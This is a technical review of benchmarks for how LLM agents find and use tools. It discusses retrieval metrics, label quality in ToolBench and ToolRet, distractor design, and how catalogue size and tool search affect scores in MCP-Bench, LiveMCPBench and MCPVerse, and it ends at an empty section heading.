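Writing a request from a set of tools makes it likely that the request has a solution, but it also shapes what the request asks for. The patient task in MCP-Bench covers body mass index, kidney function, heart risk, sodium, calcium, fluids and steroid doses before fruit. The first ten tools that MCP-Bench lists as useful for this task are in the same order as the doctor's questions, with roughly one question per tool. An agent can do much of the task by matching each phrase to a tool name, such as "Cockcroft-Gault" to `crcl_cockcroft_gault`.

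The subjects of the tasks also depend more on which tools are in the catalogue than on what users ask for. MCP-Bench has single-server tasks for all 28 of its servers, an average of two each, including a server that tells fortunes with the I Ching. ToolBench has requests written for obscure APIs just as it does for popular ones. MCP-Atlas sets shares for broad categories, such as 22% for coding and 12% for finance. Real users probably ask for directions more often than for fortune-telling, so an average score over any of these sets doesn't estimate how often an agent would satisfy them.

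Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, started from records of real conversations instead. They found that users tend to combine several simple needs in one message, leave out things they have already mentioned, and switch between giving tasks, asking follow-up questions and chatting. They used these patterns to build WildToolBench, which has 256 conversations with four tasks each. Language models still wrote the first drafts, guided by samples from the records, and people checked and corrected them. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) takes a similar approach, deriving user profiles and behaviour from real conversations.

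None of the 57 models that Yu and colleagues tested got all four tasks right in more than 15% of conversations. This figure understates how well the models handled individual tasks, because one mistake fails the whole conversation. The best model, a version of Gemini 2.0, got 61% of individual tasks right, and a model with that success rate on four unrelated tasks would complete all four 14% of the time.

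The same model got 78% of the first tasks in a conversation right but only 50% of the fourth tasks, which can depend on details from much earlier. MCP-Bench and MCP-Atlas can't measure this kind of decline because each of their tasks is a single message.

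## Testing tool discovery as a search problem

Researchers can test tool discovery without running an agent by using a set of requests labelled with the tools each one needs. Each request becomes a search query, and the tools' descriptions are the documents to search. A search program, called a *retriever*, ranks the tools, and the score depends on how high the labelled ones rank. The test never calls a tool, so broken services can't affect it, and researchers can run thousands of queries with little computation. However, it doesn't measure whether an agent would use the tools correctly once it had them.

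BM25, the simplest common retriever, scores each description by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. An *embedding model* turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It can match "somewhere to sleep" with a hotel tool even though they share no words. A *re-ranker* reorders the top results by scoring each one together with the query.

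### Recall and NDCG

*Recall@k* is the share of the needed tools that appear in the first *k* results. If a task needs two tools and only one is in the top five, recall@5 is 50%. The order within the top five does not affect the score.

*NDCG@k*, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives more credit to needed tools near the top. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Language to Action*, use the usual version, in which a tool is either relevant or not:

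$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{\text{rel}_i}{\log_2(i+1)},\qquad \text{NDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{IDCG@}k}$$

Here $\text{rel}_i$ is 1 if the tool at rank $i$ is labeled as needed for the task, and 0 otherwise. IDCG is the DCG of a perfect ranking, so the best possible score is 1, which many papers write as 100. A needed tool adds 1 to the DCG at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.43 at rank 4 and 0.39 at rank 5.

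Suppose a task needs a hotel search and a currency converter. A perfect ranking puts them first and second, for 1.63 points.

| Ranking | Points | NDCG@5 | Recall@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel search at 1, converter at 4 | 1 + 0.43 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Unlabelled hotel search at 1, labelled one at 2, converter at 5 | 0.63 + 0.39 | 0.62 | 100% |

If the unlabelled hotel search is as good as the labelled one, the second ranking is hardly worse for an agent that reads all five results. Its score still falls because the scorer counts the unlabelled search as a mistake. If either hotel search counted as correct, the second ranking would score 0.85.

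Recall has a different weakness in that it gives credit for finding only some of the tools a task needs. *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents* (Partee, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must find an issue in a project tracker and edit it. If the retriever returns only the editing tool, recall is 50%, but the agent can't do the task. *Completeness@k* avoids this by counting only the requests for which every needed tool is in the top *k*.

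### ToolBench's trained retriever

Qin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, into an embedding model for finding APIs that match ToolBench's requests. Training moved each request's embedding closer to those of the APIs that ChatGPT had listed for it, and away from those of a few other APIs. The team compared the model with BM25 and with Ada, a general-purpose embedding model from OpenAI.

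| NDCG@5 | BM25 | Ada | ToolBench's retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool | 19.7 | 58.8 | 89.7 |
| Several tools from one category | 11.0 | 30.7 | 77.9 |
| Several tools from one collection | 20.4 | 46.8 | 87.1 |
| Average | 17.0 | 45.4 | 84.9 |

This was an impressive result in 2023, but the test favoured the trained retriever. ChatGPT wrote both the training and test requests from the documentation of the correct APIs. A retriever trained on many pairs of these requests and APIs can learn patterns in ChatGPT's writing, such as how it turns an API's description into a story about a user. BM25 and Ada were not trained on these pairs. The 40-point lead over Ada therefore reflects both better searching and training on similar data, and it could be much smaller on requests from people who had never seen the catalogue.

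### Retrieved tools against oracle tools

Qin and colleagues also gave ToolLLaMA the retriever's top five APIs instead of the oracle APIs. Its average pass rate, the share of attempts that a ChatGPT judge passed, rose slightly from 66.7% to 67.3%. They say this is because the retriever found better substitutes for many of the oracle APIs.

The retriever could well have found better APIs than the oracle set. ToolLLM sampled the oracle APIs before ChatGPT wrote the requests, so they weren't necessarily the best ones for the job. The judge also preferred ToolLLaMA's attempts to ChatGPT's 63.1% of the time when ToolLLaMA used retrieved APIs, compared with 60.0% when it used the oracle APIs.

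But a gain of 0.6 points is far too small to show anything. With ToolBench's 1,100 test requests, chance alone can move the difference between two pass rates by about four points in either direction. The results for separate groups of tasks don't fit the explanation very well either:

| Tasks | Oracle APIs | Retrieved APIs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, seen in training | 57.0 | 64.0 | +7.0 |
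| One tool, new but from a familiar category | 61.0 | 64.0 | +3.0 |
| One tool, from a new category | 62.0 | 60.5 | −1.5 |
| Several tools from one category, seen in training | 77.0 | 81.5 | +4.5 |
| Several tools from one category, new category | 77.0 | 68.5 | −8.5 |
| Several tools from one collection, seen in training | 66.0 | 65.0 | −1.0 |

Retrieved APIs did worse in both groups with new categories. If good substitutes were common across the catalogue, they should have helped there too. The pattern suggests instead that the retriever works best close to its training data. But each group has only 100 or 200 tasks, so even the 8.5-point drop could be partly due to chance.

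The pass rules are also lenient. If none of the available APIs is relevant, the task counts as unsolvable and an agent that gives up passes, so a bad search can turn a failure into a pass. Retrieval may also have made some tasks easier by giving ToolLLaMA only five APIs to choose from, when the oracle set for a multi-tool task could have up to 15. A proper test of the substitutes explanation would check whether ToolLLaMA relied on a substitute in the tasks it passed only with retrieved APIs.

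In *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced ToolBench's oracle APIs with ones retrieved by bge-large, a general-purpose embedding model. GPT-3.5's pass rate on single-tool tasks fell from 62.0% to 50.6%. ToolBench's near tie therefore applies, at best, to a retriever trained on the benchmark's own kind of request.

### ToolRet and the cost of a bigger catalogue

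To test retrievers more widely, Shi and colleagues merged 34 datasets, including ToolBench, into a benchmark called ToolRet. It has 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools. Most of the tools are web APIs, and the rest are code functions and apps described in ordinary prose. The researchers grouped similar requests and kept one from each group so that large datasets wouldn't dominate the benchmark.

The best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, had an average NDCG@10 of 33.8, and BM25 had 22.3. Adding a re-ranker raised the best score only to 35.5, and some re-rankers made the results worse.

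When Shi and colleagues let each request search only the tools of its own dataset, NV-Embed-v1 scored 59.7, about 26 points higher than with the merged catalogue. Some of that gap must reflect worse retrieval, because a bigger catalogue has more tools that look right but aren't. But the merged catalogue also has more tools from other datasets that could do the job but aren't labelled as correct for that request. The two scores alone don't show how much of the gap comes from each cause.

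Retrievers have improved since then. Partee and colleagues at Arcade.dev, a company that sells agents access to tools, tested its own search system on a slightly larger version of ToolRet. The system ranked all of a request's labelled tools in the top ten for 45.2% of requests, compared with 28.8% for BM25. More than half of the requests were still missing at least one labelled tool.

Comparing these figures with those in other papers is risky. For web APIs, BM25's recall@10 was 40.4% in Partee and colleagues' harness but 24.6% in Shi and colleagues', though both tested essentially the same method. Choices such as which parts of the documentation to search can change a score by that much. It is safer to compare each system's improvement over BM25 in the same harness, as Partee and colleagues recommend.

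### Missing labels and near-duplicates

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that several datasets may contain good tools for a request in ToolRet, but only those from the request's original dataset have labels. They argue that this matches real life, where people want the most suitable tool and a retriever should be able to recognise it. For a request to search the news in Chinese, for instance, a search tool with a language setting is better than one without.

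This is unconvincing because nobody compared all 43,215 tools and labelled the best ones. The labels mostly reflect which tools the original dataset had paired with the request. An example from Shi and colleagues shows how poor these labels can be. The user wants a grocery shop near 123 Main Street with a good selection of limes for Easter. One labelled tool searches for a grocery, another returns a random pastry recipe containing a given ingredient, and the third lists foods with their nutritional content. A retriever gets more credit for choosing the pastry recipe tool than for choosing an excellent shop finder from another dataset.

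Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated*, measured how many good tools lack labels. They used 7,360 ToolRet requests with expanded tool documentation, and added labels in three steps:

1. **Split the request.** A language model wrote one smaller request for each labelled tool, without naming the tool.
2. **Find alternatives.** An embedding model picked 20 candidates for each smaller request, and GPT-4o mini judged which could do the same job.
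3. **Check the combinations.** Claude Sonnet 5 removed sets of tools that wouldn't work together. For example, if one tool needs an identifier that another returns, both have to come from the same platform.

At least one alternative was found for 67.9% of the smaller requests. The average number of accepted tool sets per full request rose from one to 5.3. For example, a request for historical events on a given date had a single labelled tool, but four others were judged equivalent.

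With the new labels, a ranking's score is the highest it gets against any accepted set. Average NDCG@10 rose by 5 to 7 points for the eight general-purpose retrievers. An extra label can raise a score but never lower it, even if the label is wrong, so the result depends on how reliable the language models' judgments were.

The new labels also reduced the apparent benefit of training. Two models trained for tool search beat their untrained versions by 6.4 and 7.2 points with the original labels, but by only 4.5 and 3.8 with the new ones. Zhu and colleagues conclude that 30% to 47% of the original gain came from the labelling. This makes the concern about ToolBench's trained retriever more credible, since it too learned from labels that listed one set of tools per request. The exact percentages are less certain because the untrained version of the larger model had picked the candidates for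 the new labels, which may have given it an advantage in the retest.

Adding labels for near-duplicates is hard because tools with similar descriptions may not be interchangeable. In its study of ToolBench, *From Relevance to Validity* (2026) counts a tool as valid only if it supports the operation and the inputs that the task requires. Two of the five historical-events tools have "today" in their names. If one of them accepts only the current date, it can't answer a question asked in December about events on 14 July. Someone therefore has to check the schema or try the call before a label can be trusted.

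### Whose words make up the query

A retriever's score also depends on who wrote the query and what information they had. ToolRet includes an optional instruction with each request, describing the functions the tools should have. For a request to transcribe an audio file, the instruction specifies tools that process audio and produce accurate text. GPT-4o wrote most of these instructions after being given the labelled tools. Adding the instructions raised NV-Embed-v1's NDCG@10 from 33.8 to 42.7 and BM25's from 22.3 to 36.5.

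BM25 only matches words, so its large gain suggests that the instructions share many words with the right tools' descriptions. A real agent would have to come up with those words without having seen the answer, so the scores without instructions better indicate how well a retriever would handle a user's own message.

An agent can still help by rewriting the message. In Fei, Zheng and Feng (2025), in *MCP-Zero*, the agent writes a short request with two parts, the kind of server it needs and the operation it wants to carry out. The system uses the first part to narrow down the servers and the second to rank their tools. It then combines the two similarity scores:

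$$\text{score}=(s_{\text{server}}\times s_{\text{tool}})\times\max(s_{\text{server}},s_{\text{tool}})$$

The last factor favours a very close match on one part over two middling matches. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 score 0.41, while 0.67 and 0.67 score only 0.30, although the product in the brackets is about the same.

Fei and colleagues collected 2,797 tools from 308 MCP servers. They tested whether a model could find a target tool from a task description when the pool held as many as all 2,797. Their method helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not GPT-4.1, which already did well when its prompt included every tool.

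The effect of rewriting is clearest in their other test, which used 48 tools from API-Bank. These figures show how often the first choice was correct, with ranges across the three models:

| Method | Single question | Longer conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Search with the user's words | 72% | 65% |
| Search with the model's words | 95–97% | 90–95% |
| No search, all tools in the prompt | 69–95% | 60–93% |

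Searching with the model's words was much more accurate than searching with the user's. But the test used only 48 tools, and it skipped the first stage of the system because API-Bank doesn't group its tools into servers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini also did about as well with all the tools in the prompt. For them, the main benefit was a shorter prompt, which fell from an average of more than 6,000 tokens to between 100 and 160.

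In *HumanMCP*, Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) tried to make user queries more realistic. They had GPT-4o mini write queries for about 2,800 tools from the MCP-Zero collection in five styles, from a novice describing a problem to an expert naming the exact tool. GPT-4o sent back any queries that were irrelevant, unnatural or out of character.

In their largest search test, a retriever picked ten tools out of 2,000, and Gemini 2.0 Flash chose one of the ten.

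| Retriever | Correct tool in the top ten | Gemini chose it |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 61.1% | 59% |
| TF-IDF, another word-matching method | 75.2% | 68% |
| MiniLM, a small embedding model | 87.6% | 76% |
| None, all 2,000 tools in the prompt | – | 65% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse with BM25's shortlist than with no retriever. A shortlist makes the choice easier, but it sometimes leaves out the correct tool, and then no model can choose it. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model, and a newer one might lose less accuracy with 2,000 tools in its prompt. That would make it harder for a retriever to improve the results.

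Laddha and colleagues acknowledge that HumanMCP's queries are too clean to resemble many real ones, with few typos or half-finished sentences. Each query also has exactly one correct tool, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a retriever can find a whole set of tools. Because one of the five query styles names the tool, an average over all five can hide poor results on vague requests, which are the hardest to search with.

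ToolRet has a different problem, because it takes its requests from older datasets, including ToolBench, whose test requests Iskander and colleagues often found faulty. When a request makes little sense, a low retrieval score may be due more to the request than to the retriever.

### Recommending servers

Sometimes an agent or its developer has to choose a server before searching its tools. To help with this choice, He and colleagues built Task2MCP, a dataset of 5,642 servers from three online directories and 4,800 software development tasks. A language model drafted the tasks to cover 16 types of activity, and people reviewed them. The researchers then matched tasks to servers by category and description, had a language model look for mistakes, and reviewed the doubtful cases themselves.

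Their recommender, T2MRec, ranks servers mainly by how well their text matches the task. It gives a 10% weight to practical fit, such as the programming language, because a server can match the topic and still not work in the developer's setup. It then adds servers similar to the best matches. For a task about extracting tables from a PDF, this could add a server that reads scanned pages, even if scans aren't in the task description. Finally, GPT-5.2 orders the candidates.

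T2MRec had a recall@10 of 67.0% and an NDCG@10 of 66.3. He and colleagues compared it with eleven other methods, the best of which had 65.3% and 55.0. On these figures, T2MRec is only slightly better at finding relevant servers but much better at ranking them near the top.

There are reasons to doubt the comparison, though. None of the eleven competing methods was BM25 or an ordinary embedding search, the obvious alternatives. Several were product-recommendation methods that rely on past choices, which don't exist for a new task.

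The figures are also hard to reconcile. LightGCN, one of the rivals, had a recall@5 of 40.5%, exactly five times the share of its top-five results that were correct, 8.1%. This is possible only if each task for which LightGCN found a relevant server had just one relevant server. If every task had just one, no method could have more than 20% of its top-five results correct, yet T2MRec had 42%. He and colleagues may have scored the two methods against different sets of labels.

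He et al. also point out that an unlabelled server may be relevant, but their scoring still treats it as wrong, as ToolRet's does with unlabelled tools.

### One search before the work begins

Like ToolBench's retriever, ToolRet searches only once, using the original request. But a request often doesn't mention everything the agent will need. Fei and colleagues give the example of "Debug the file", which requires tools for opening the file, analysing the code and running it. The tools the agent needs may depend on what it finds in the file.

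This happens often with business software. Partee and colleagues found that 504 of the 1,181 Arcade tools they examined (43%) need an identifier that the agent can get only from an earlier call. For example, a user might ask an agent to close the ticket about the broken login page. The user mentions only closing the ticket, but the agent also needs a tool to look up its number. A retriever that searches with the user's words could easily miss that tool.

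An agent can avoid this by working out the steps and searching for each one, as MCP-Zero's does, but then it may search for the wrong things. Partee and colleagues checked this in 327 sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using a catalogue of 100 tools. The agent described the tasks it needed tools for, and its first search returned every required tool in 304 sessions. In the other 23, it missed a total of 24 required tools. Partee and colleagues attribute only one of these misses to the ranking, and most to how the agent had divided up the work. A retrieval benchmark with ready-made queries can't detect such mistakes, because the agent never has to decide what to search for.

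## Testing tool discovery while an agent works

Outside a retrieval test, an agent has to realise that it needs a tool, find it, recognise it and call it correctly, often several times in one task. How much of this a benchmark tests depends on which tools the harness gives the agent. Designers use four set-ups:

- **Only the needed tools.** ToolBench's main results come from this set-up, which tests almost no discovery.
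- **The needed tools plus distractors.** MCP-Bench and MCP-Atlas work this way, as does a benchmark by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPAgentBench*. A good score shows that the agent can pick the right tools from a list, but the list is certain to contain them.
- **The whole catalogue in the prompt.** Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MCPVerse*, load up to 552 tools at once. The agent has to pick from a very long list, though it still doesn't have to search. A low score may be due to the length of the prompt rather than the difficulty of choosing.
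- **A search tool.** In *LiveMCPBench*, the agent has to search a catalogue of 527 tools. This is the closest of the four to real discovery in a large catalogue, but the score also depends on the search program that comes with the benchmark.

### How designers choose distractors

In MCP-Atlas, Bandi and colleagues give the agent much shorter tool lists than MCP-Bench, which adds ten extra servers and more than 100 distractors. Each MCP-Atlas task comes with 6 to 37 tools. The average is 15.2, made up of 4.1 tools that the task needs and 11.1 distractors. In MCPAgentBench's main test, the list always has 20 tools. The harness includes the ones the task needs and fills the remaining places with a sample of others, some unrelated and some easy to confuse with the right ones.

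The number of distractors is a poor guide to difficulty. MCP-Bench adds whole servers, which can be easy to rule out. An agent planning a camping trip, for example, is unlikely to need any of the 22 tools on a medical calculator server. Bandi and colleagues choose distractors from categories similar to those of the needed tools, and eleven of these could easily cause more mistakes than 100 unrelated ones.

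In *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark about predicting faults in industrial machines, agents called a distractor tool for loading weather data whenever a request mentioned "environmental conditions", even if the request had nothing to do with the weather.

If a distractor can also do the job, an agent that uses it hasn't made a mistake. The agent still gets credit in MCP-Atlas, which grades the final answer, but fails in MCPAgentBench, which compares the agent's calls with a single accepted solution. Liu and colleagues edited their 178 tasks and 141 tools by hand to leave only one solution for each task, but that is hard to guarantee when the distractors vary.

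### Why 15 tools and thousands are different problems

A model with 15 tools in its prompt can read and compare every description, so it only has to recognise the right tool. If it has to search through thousands of tools instead, it must describe a tool it hasn't seen, and it can't tell what the search left out.

In one LiveMCPBench task, the agent had to summarise the day's news and save the summary as a PDF. An agent might search for one tool that does both, although the catalogue has separate tools for news and PDFs. A model with both tools in its prompt would be much less likely to make that mistake.

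A large catalogue also contains more tools that look suitable for a task but aren't. If one tool in a hundred wrongly appears suitable for finding a hotel, a random list of 15 will usually include none of them, but a catalogue of 3,000 will include about 30, more than enough to fill the first five search results.

Missed tools add up as well. If a task needs four tools and the agent has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, its chance of finding all four is

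$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

An agent with a 90% chance of finding each tool will miss at least one in about a third of tasks that need four tools. MCP-Atlas tasks need about four on average, but some need eight, and the agent would have only a 43% chance of finding all eight. To find all four tools 90% of the time, it would need a 97.4% chance of finding each.

The chances aren't independent. A search that finds the tool for looking up a ticket will often find the one for closing it too, because both are on the same server and have similar descriptions. Misses therefore tend to occur together in the same tasks, and the chance of finding all four tools is between 66% and 90%. An agent can also search again. If a second search had the same 90% chance of finding each missing tool, the agent would end up with all four 96% of the time. But a second search with similar words will probably fail for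 the same reason as the first.

### LiveMCPBench: searching during the task

LiveMCPBench's agent has one function that searches the catalogue and another that calls a tool. It can search any number of times during a task. Each search returns the five best matches, ranked with the same formula as MCP-Zero.

Claude Sonnet 4 completed 79% of the 95 tasks, while most of the other eleven models completed between 30% and 50%.

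| Model | Searches per task | Tools used per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.4 | 1.0 | 41% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2 | 1.2 | 31% |

Models that searched only once or twice did badly, perhaps because they stopped looking too soon. A task that needs three different tools is hard to finish after one search. But more searching didn't always help. Opus 4 searched more than Sonnet 4 and completed fewer tasks, and GPT-5 searched as often as Sonnet 4 with much less success.

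*LiveMCPBench* also reports what happened when Claude Sonnet 4 got a different number of search results:

| Results per search | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64% |
| 5 | 79% |
| 10 | 79% |

With only one search result, the agent completed 14 fewer tasks. Increasing the number of results from five to ten made no difference, which the paper attributes to the search program's failure to find more useful tools. It is also possible that most of the remaining failures were unrelated to search.

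Human reviewers sorted the failures of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 into types. Some failures came from bad queries, such as a search for a single tool to handle both news and PDFs. In others, the query was good but the search program didn't find the right tool. This second type made up nearly half of all failures. In one case, the task was to convert a YouTube video to MP3. The catalogue had a suitable tool, but its description was about extracting audio tracks, so the search program could miss it.

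Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 failed only 48 tasks between them, so the shares are rough, and they may differ for weaker models. Still, a LiveMCPBench score partly measures the search program. Every model used the same one, which makes the comparison fairer, but all of them might do better with another. Replacing the embedding model made little difference, with Sonnet 4 going from 79% to 77%. A different way of searching, such as adding a re-ranker, might matter more.

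### What tool definitions cost

Without a search tool, the harness has to put the definition of every available tool in the prompt. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example with five servers and 58 tools, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens. GitHub's 35 tools account for 26,000 of these and Slack's 11 tools for 21,000.

That is about 950 tokens per tool. MCPVerse's tools average only about 270 tokens each, but there are 552 of them, so they total 147,000 tokens. At MCPVerse's rate, ToolBench's 16,464 APIs would take up 4.4 million tokens, more than four times GPT-5.4's context window.

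Long definitions cause three problems:

- **Money and time.** The model normally gets the definitions again in every round. Over 20 rounds, MCPVerse's full catalogue would come to 2.9 million tokens. Providers can store the repeated part of a prompt to make this cheaper.
- **Space.** Claude Sonnet 4 could take in 200,000 tokens in Lei and colleagues' tests. With the full catalogue loaded, it had about 53,000 left for the request, the tool results and its own reasoning.
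- **Mistakes.** Anthropic's *Tool search*, a documentation page, warns that models choose tools less accurately when more than 30 to 50 are loaded.

The last figure depends on the model and on how similar the tools are, so it can't be a fixed limit. *ComplexMCP* (2026) varied the number of distractors from zero to the full set for four models. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 performed much worse with more than 300 tools to choose from, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly maintained their performance.

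### Tool search in commercial models

AI companies now offer tool search as a product feature. In Anthropic's version, released in November 2025, the developer marks which tools to leave out of the prompt. Claude starts with a search function and perhaps a few tools that it uses often. When it searches by keyword or text pattern, the system adds the full definitions of matching tools to its input. In Anthropic's example, this cuts the tokens used before any work begins from 77,000 to 8,700.

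OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* describes a similar feature from March 2026. GPT-5.4 gets a short list of the available tools and looks up a tool's definition when it needs it. This is easier than searching in LiveMCPBench, because the model can see from the start which tools exist.

*Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (Gupta, Vajreshwari and colleagues, 2026) used MCP-Bench's 104 tasks to test loading tool definitions on demand. In one version, the agent chose a server and then loaded all of that server's definitions. In the other, it first saw only the names of the server's tools, then loaded the definitions it wanted.

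| Model and test | Every definition loaded | Definitions on demand |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's internal tests | 49% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's internal tests | 79.5% | 88.1% |
| GPT-5.4, 250 MCP-Atlas tasks | Scores not published | Same accuracy, 47% fewer tokens |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, MCP-Bench tasks | 4.38 out of 10 | 4.11 by server, 3.62 by tool |

Loading tools on demand helped the Claude models, made no difference to GPT-5.4's accuracy and made Kimi K2 Thinking perform worse. It's hard to say why the results differ, since the tests used different tasks and tools. Anthropic doesn't describe its internal tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Opus 4.5 gained much less than Opus 4, perhaps because it was already better at handling long tool lists.

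Gupta and colleagues think Kimi K2 Thinking did worse because its developers hadn't trained it to work with a partial view of its tools. Their results suggest that training helps. A small model, Qwen3-4B, scored 2.36 when it loaded tools one at a time and 3.48 after reinforcement learning on similar tasks. Some of that gain probably came from using the tools better rather than finding them.

The token savings aren't comparable either. Anthropic reports an 85% saving, but counts only the tokens used before the agent starts work. OpenAI's 47% covers whole tasks, including tool results, which tool search doesn't shorten. For Kimi K2 Thinking, loading individual tools saved 23%.

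OpenAI made tool discovery harder than it normally is in MCP-Atlas by giving GPT-5.4 access to all 36 servers, with 220 tools, instead of the usual list of 6 to 37 tools. It didn't report the model's accuracy on the same 250 tasks with the usual lists, so the results don't show whether the extra tools lowered accuracy.

### Why one score can't isolate discovery

An agent can fail after finding every tool it needs, and it can succeed without finding them. If $F$ means that it found all the needed tools and $C$ means that its answer was correct, then

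$$P(C)=P(F)\,P(C\mid F)+P(\text{not }F)\,P(C\mid \text{not }F)$$

A benchmark score estimates $P(C)$, and very different agents can get the same score. Suppose for now that an agent never succeeds without the needed tools. One agent finds them in 95% of tasks and gets 63% of those tasks right. Another finds them in only 65% of tasks but gets 92% of those right. Both score about 60%. A better search program would help the second agent a lot more, because the first already finds the tools in nearly every task.

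A right answer is weak evidence that an agent discovered the needed tools, especially if the model is strong, because agents can succeed without them. *ToolMATH* (2026) tests models on maths problems with the needed tools present and with only distractors. In one setting, GPT-4o mini solved 87% of three-step problems with the needed tools and 69% without them, presumably because it could do much of the maths itself or make do with other tools. Llama 3 8B, a weaker model, dropped from 46% to 17% in the same setting.

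Without a list of the tools an agent had, its failure to finish a task can be mistaken for a failure to find the right tool. *Explore Separately, Adopt Selectively* (2026) reports an experiment where GPT-6-Luna got all the tools it needed and no distractors. It failed 18 tasks, and in 15 of them it stopped early because it concluded that no available tool could finish the job.

The same paper tested an agent that tries several approaches separately before settling on one. This agent completed 88% of the tasks with about 40 "blockers" (variants of the needed tools that get in the way) added to its tool list. It did better than the ordinary agent did with only the right tools. A change to the harness can therefore make up for a harder list, and a single score would not show either effect.

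Reading the trajectories, as LiveMCPBench's reviewers did, helps explain why agents fail, but each failure has to be given a single label even when it has several causes. Bandi and colleagues attributed only 9% of failures on MCP-Atlas to choosing the wrong tool, but agents there chose from lists of about 15 tools, so the figure can't be applied to a catalogue of hundreds.

### The same tasks with different lists

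A better way to isolate discovery is to run the same tasks several times with the same model, prompts, step limit and grader, changing only the list of tools. The agent gets only the tools the task needs (the oracle tools) in one run, the oracle tools plus distractors in another, and the full catalogue in a third. The drop from the first score to the second shows the effect of having to choose among tools, and the drop from the second to the third shows the effect of a bigger catalogue.

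Bandi and colleagues leave tests of this kind to future work. Lei and colleagues came close with MCPVerse, running its 250 tasks first with only the servers each task needed, then with the 32 servers that at least one task needed, and finally with all 65 servers.

| Model | Needed servers only | 32 servers, over 220 tools | 65 servers, 552 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3% | 62.4% | 44.2% |
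| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 44.8% | 53.2% | 31.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 55.0% | 59.1% | Not run |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 56.6% | 52.1% | Not run |
| GPT-5 | 68.1% | 23.4%, with a different interface | Not run |

Three models did better, some only slightly, with more than 220 tools than with only the ones they needed. With 250 tasks, chance can move the difference between two scores by about nine points, so the improvement may not be real. But extra tools could plausibly help a model recover from an error. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4 got an error in both setups because it gave a tool the wrong type of value for a login setting. With only the needed servers, it gave up, but with the longer list it switched to a general tool for fetching web pages and finished the task.

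Oracle tools therefore don't give the highest possible score. Extra tools can distract an agent, but they can also help it complete a task it would otherwise fail, and the difference between two runs shows only the net effect. MCPAgentBench accepts only one solution, so extra tools can't help in this way. The three models that Liu and colleagues tested scored slightly lower as the tool list grew. This measures distraction more cleanly but is less like real use, where any tool that produces the answer is acceptable.

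With all 552 tools, Claude Sonnet 4's score fell by 18 points and Qwen3-235B-2507's by 22, which is too much to be chance. Missed tools may not be the main cause, because misses compound and should therefore hurt tasks that need several tools the most. Claude's score fell from 76% to 46% on the easiest tasks, which need a single tool, but only from 51% to 46% on the hardest. Qwen lost the most on tasks of medium difficulty. Something else may be involved, such as the 147,000 tokens of definitions in the prompt.

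GPT-5's drop from 68% to 23% is even weaker evidence about discovery. Lei and colleagues report that GPT-5's interface allowed only 128 tools, so they wrote the definitions for the longer list into the prompt as ordinary text. When they did the same with Claude Sonnet 4, which didn't need this workaround, its score on the longer list fell from 62% to 15%, and it often made up the tools' responses. Most of GPT-5's drop could therefore be due to putting the definitions in the prompt.

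Lei and colleagues also tried a search step, in which the model described the servers it needed and an embedding model picked the five closest matches. With this step, GPT-5 scored 45%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40%, and Qwen3-235B-2507 scored 39%. Claude's score was a little lower than with all 552 tools in the prompt, and Qwen's was much higher. This was a weaker form of search than LiveMCPBench's because the harness searched only once, before the work began, and for whole servers.

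*PHMForge* tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 with and without distractor tools, and the agent completed 12.4 percentage points more of the work without them. In another test, the agent completed 75% of the work when the prompt included the data it needed and 53% when it had to find and load the right dataset itself. In this benchmark, finding the data was a bigger problem than ignoring the wrong tools.

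A cleaner version of the experiment would need simulated tools, so that a service failure in one run couldn't be mistaken for a discovery problem. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) describes a suitable design, with a simulated workplace of 42 tools and tasks that a reference program can solve. It adds as many as 1,958 real tools from a public catalogue as distractors, so the same tasks can run with 42, 200 or 2,000 tools. A program checks whether the agent made the right changes.

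Two more runs would make the results easier to interpret. One would leave out the needed tools, as in *ToolMATH*, to show how often the agent succeeds without them. The other would give the agent only the needed tools but add irrelevant text until the prompt was as long as the full catalogue. If the score fell as far as it does with the full catalogue, prompt length would be the problem, and a better way of choosing tools wouldn't fix it.

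## ToolBench's pass rate and win rate

Qin and colleagues did not write reference solutions for ToolBench's test requests. Live APIs change, so a stored answer or list of correct calls would soon be out of date. Most requests also have many possible solutions. In one of their examples, a user wants a birthday surprise for a friend whose favourite actress is Hailee Steinfeld. The agent looks up her recent films and suggests a Spider-Woman mask, because she voiced the character, but a film poster might do just as well.

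ToolBench uses a system called ToolEval, in which ChatGPT grades the agent's attempts because human grading would have taken too long. ToolEval produces two scores. The *pass rate* is the share of requests that the agent completes successfully within its limits. The *win rate* is how often ChatGPT rates the agent's attempt above a baseline's. ChatGPT gives each verdict at least four times, and the majority counts.

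### What counts as a pass

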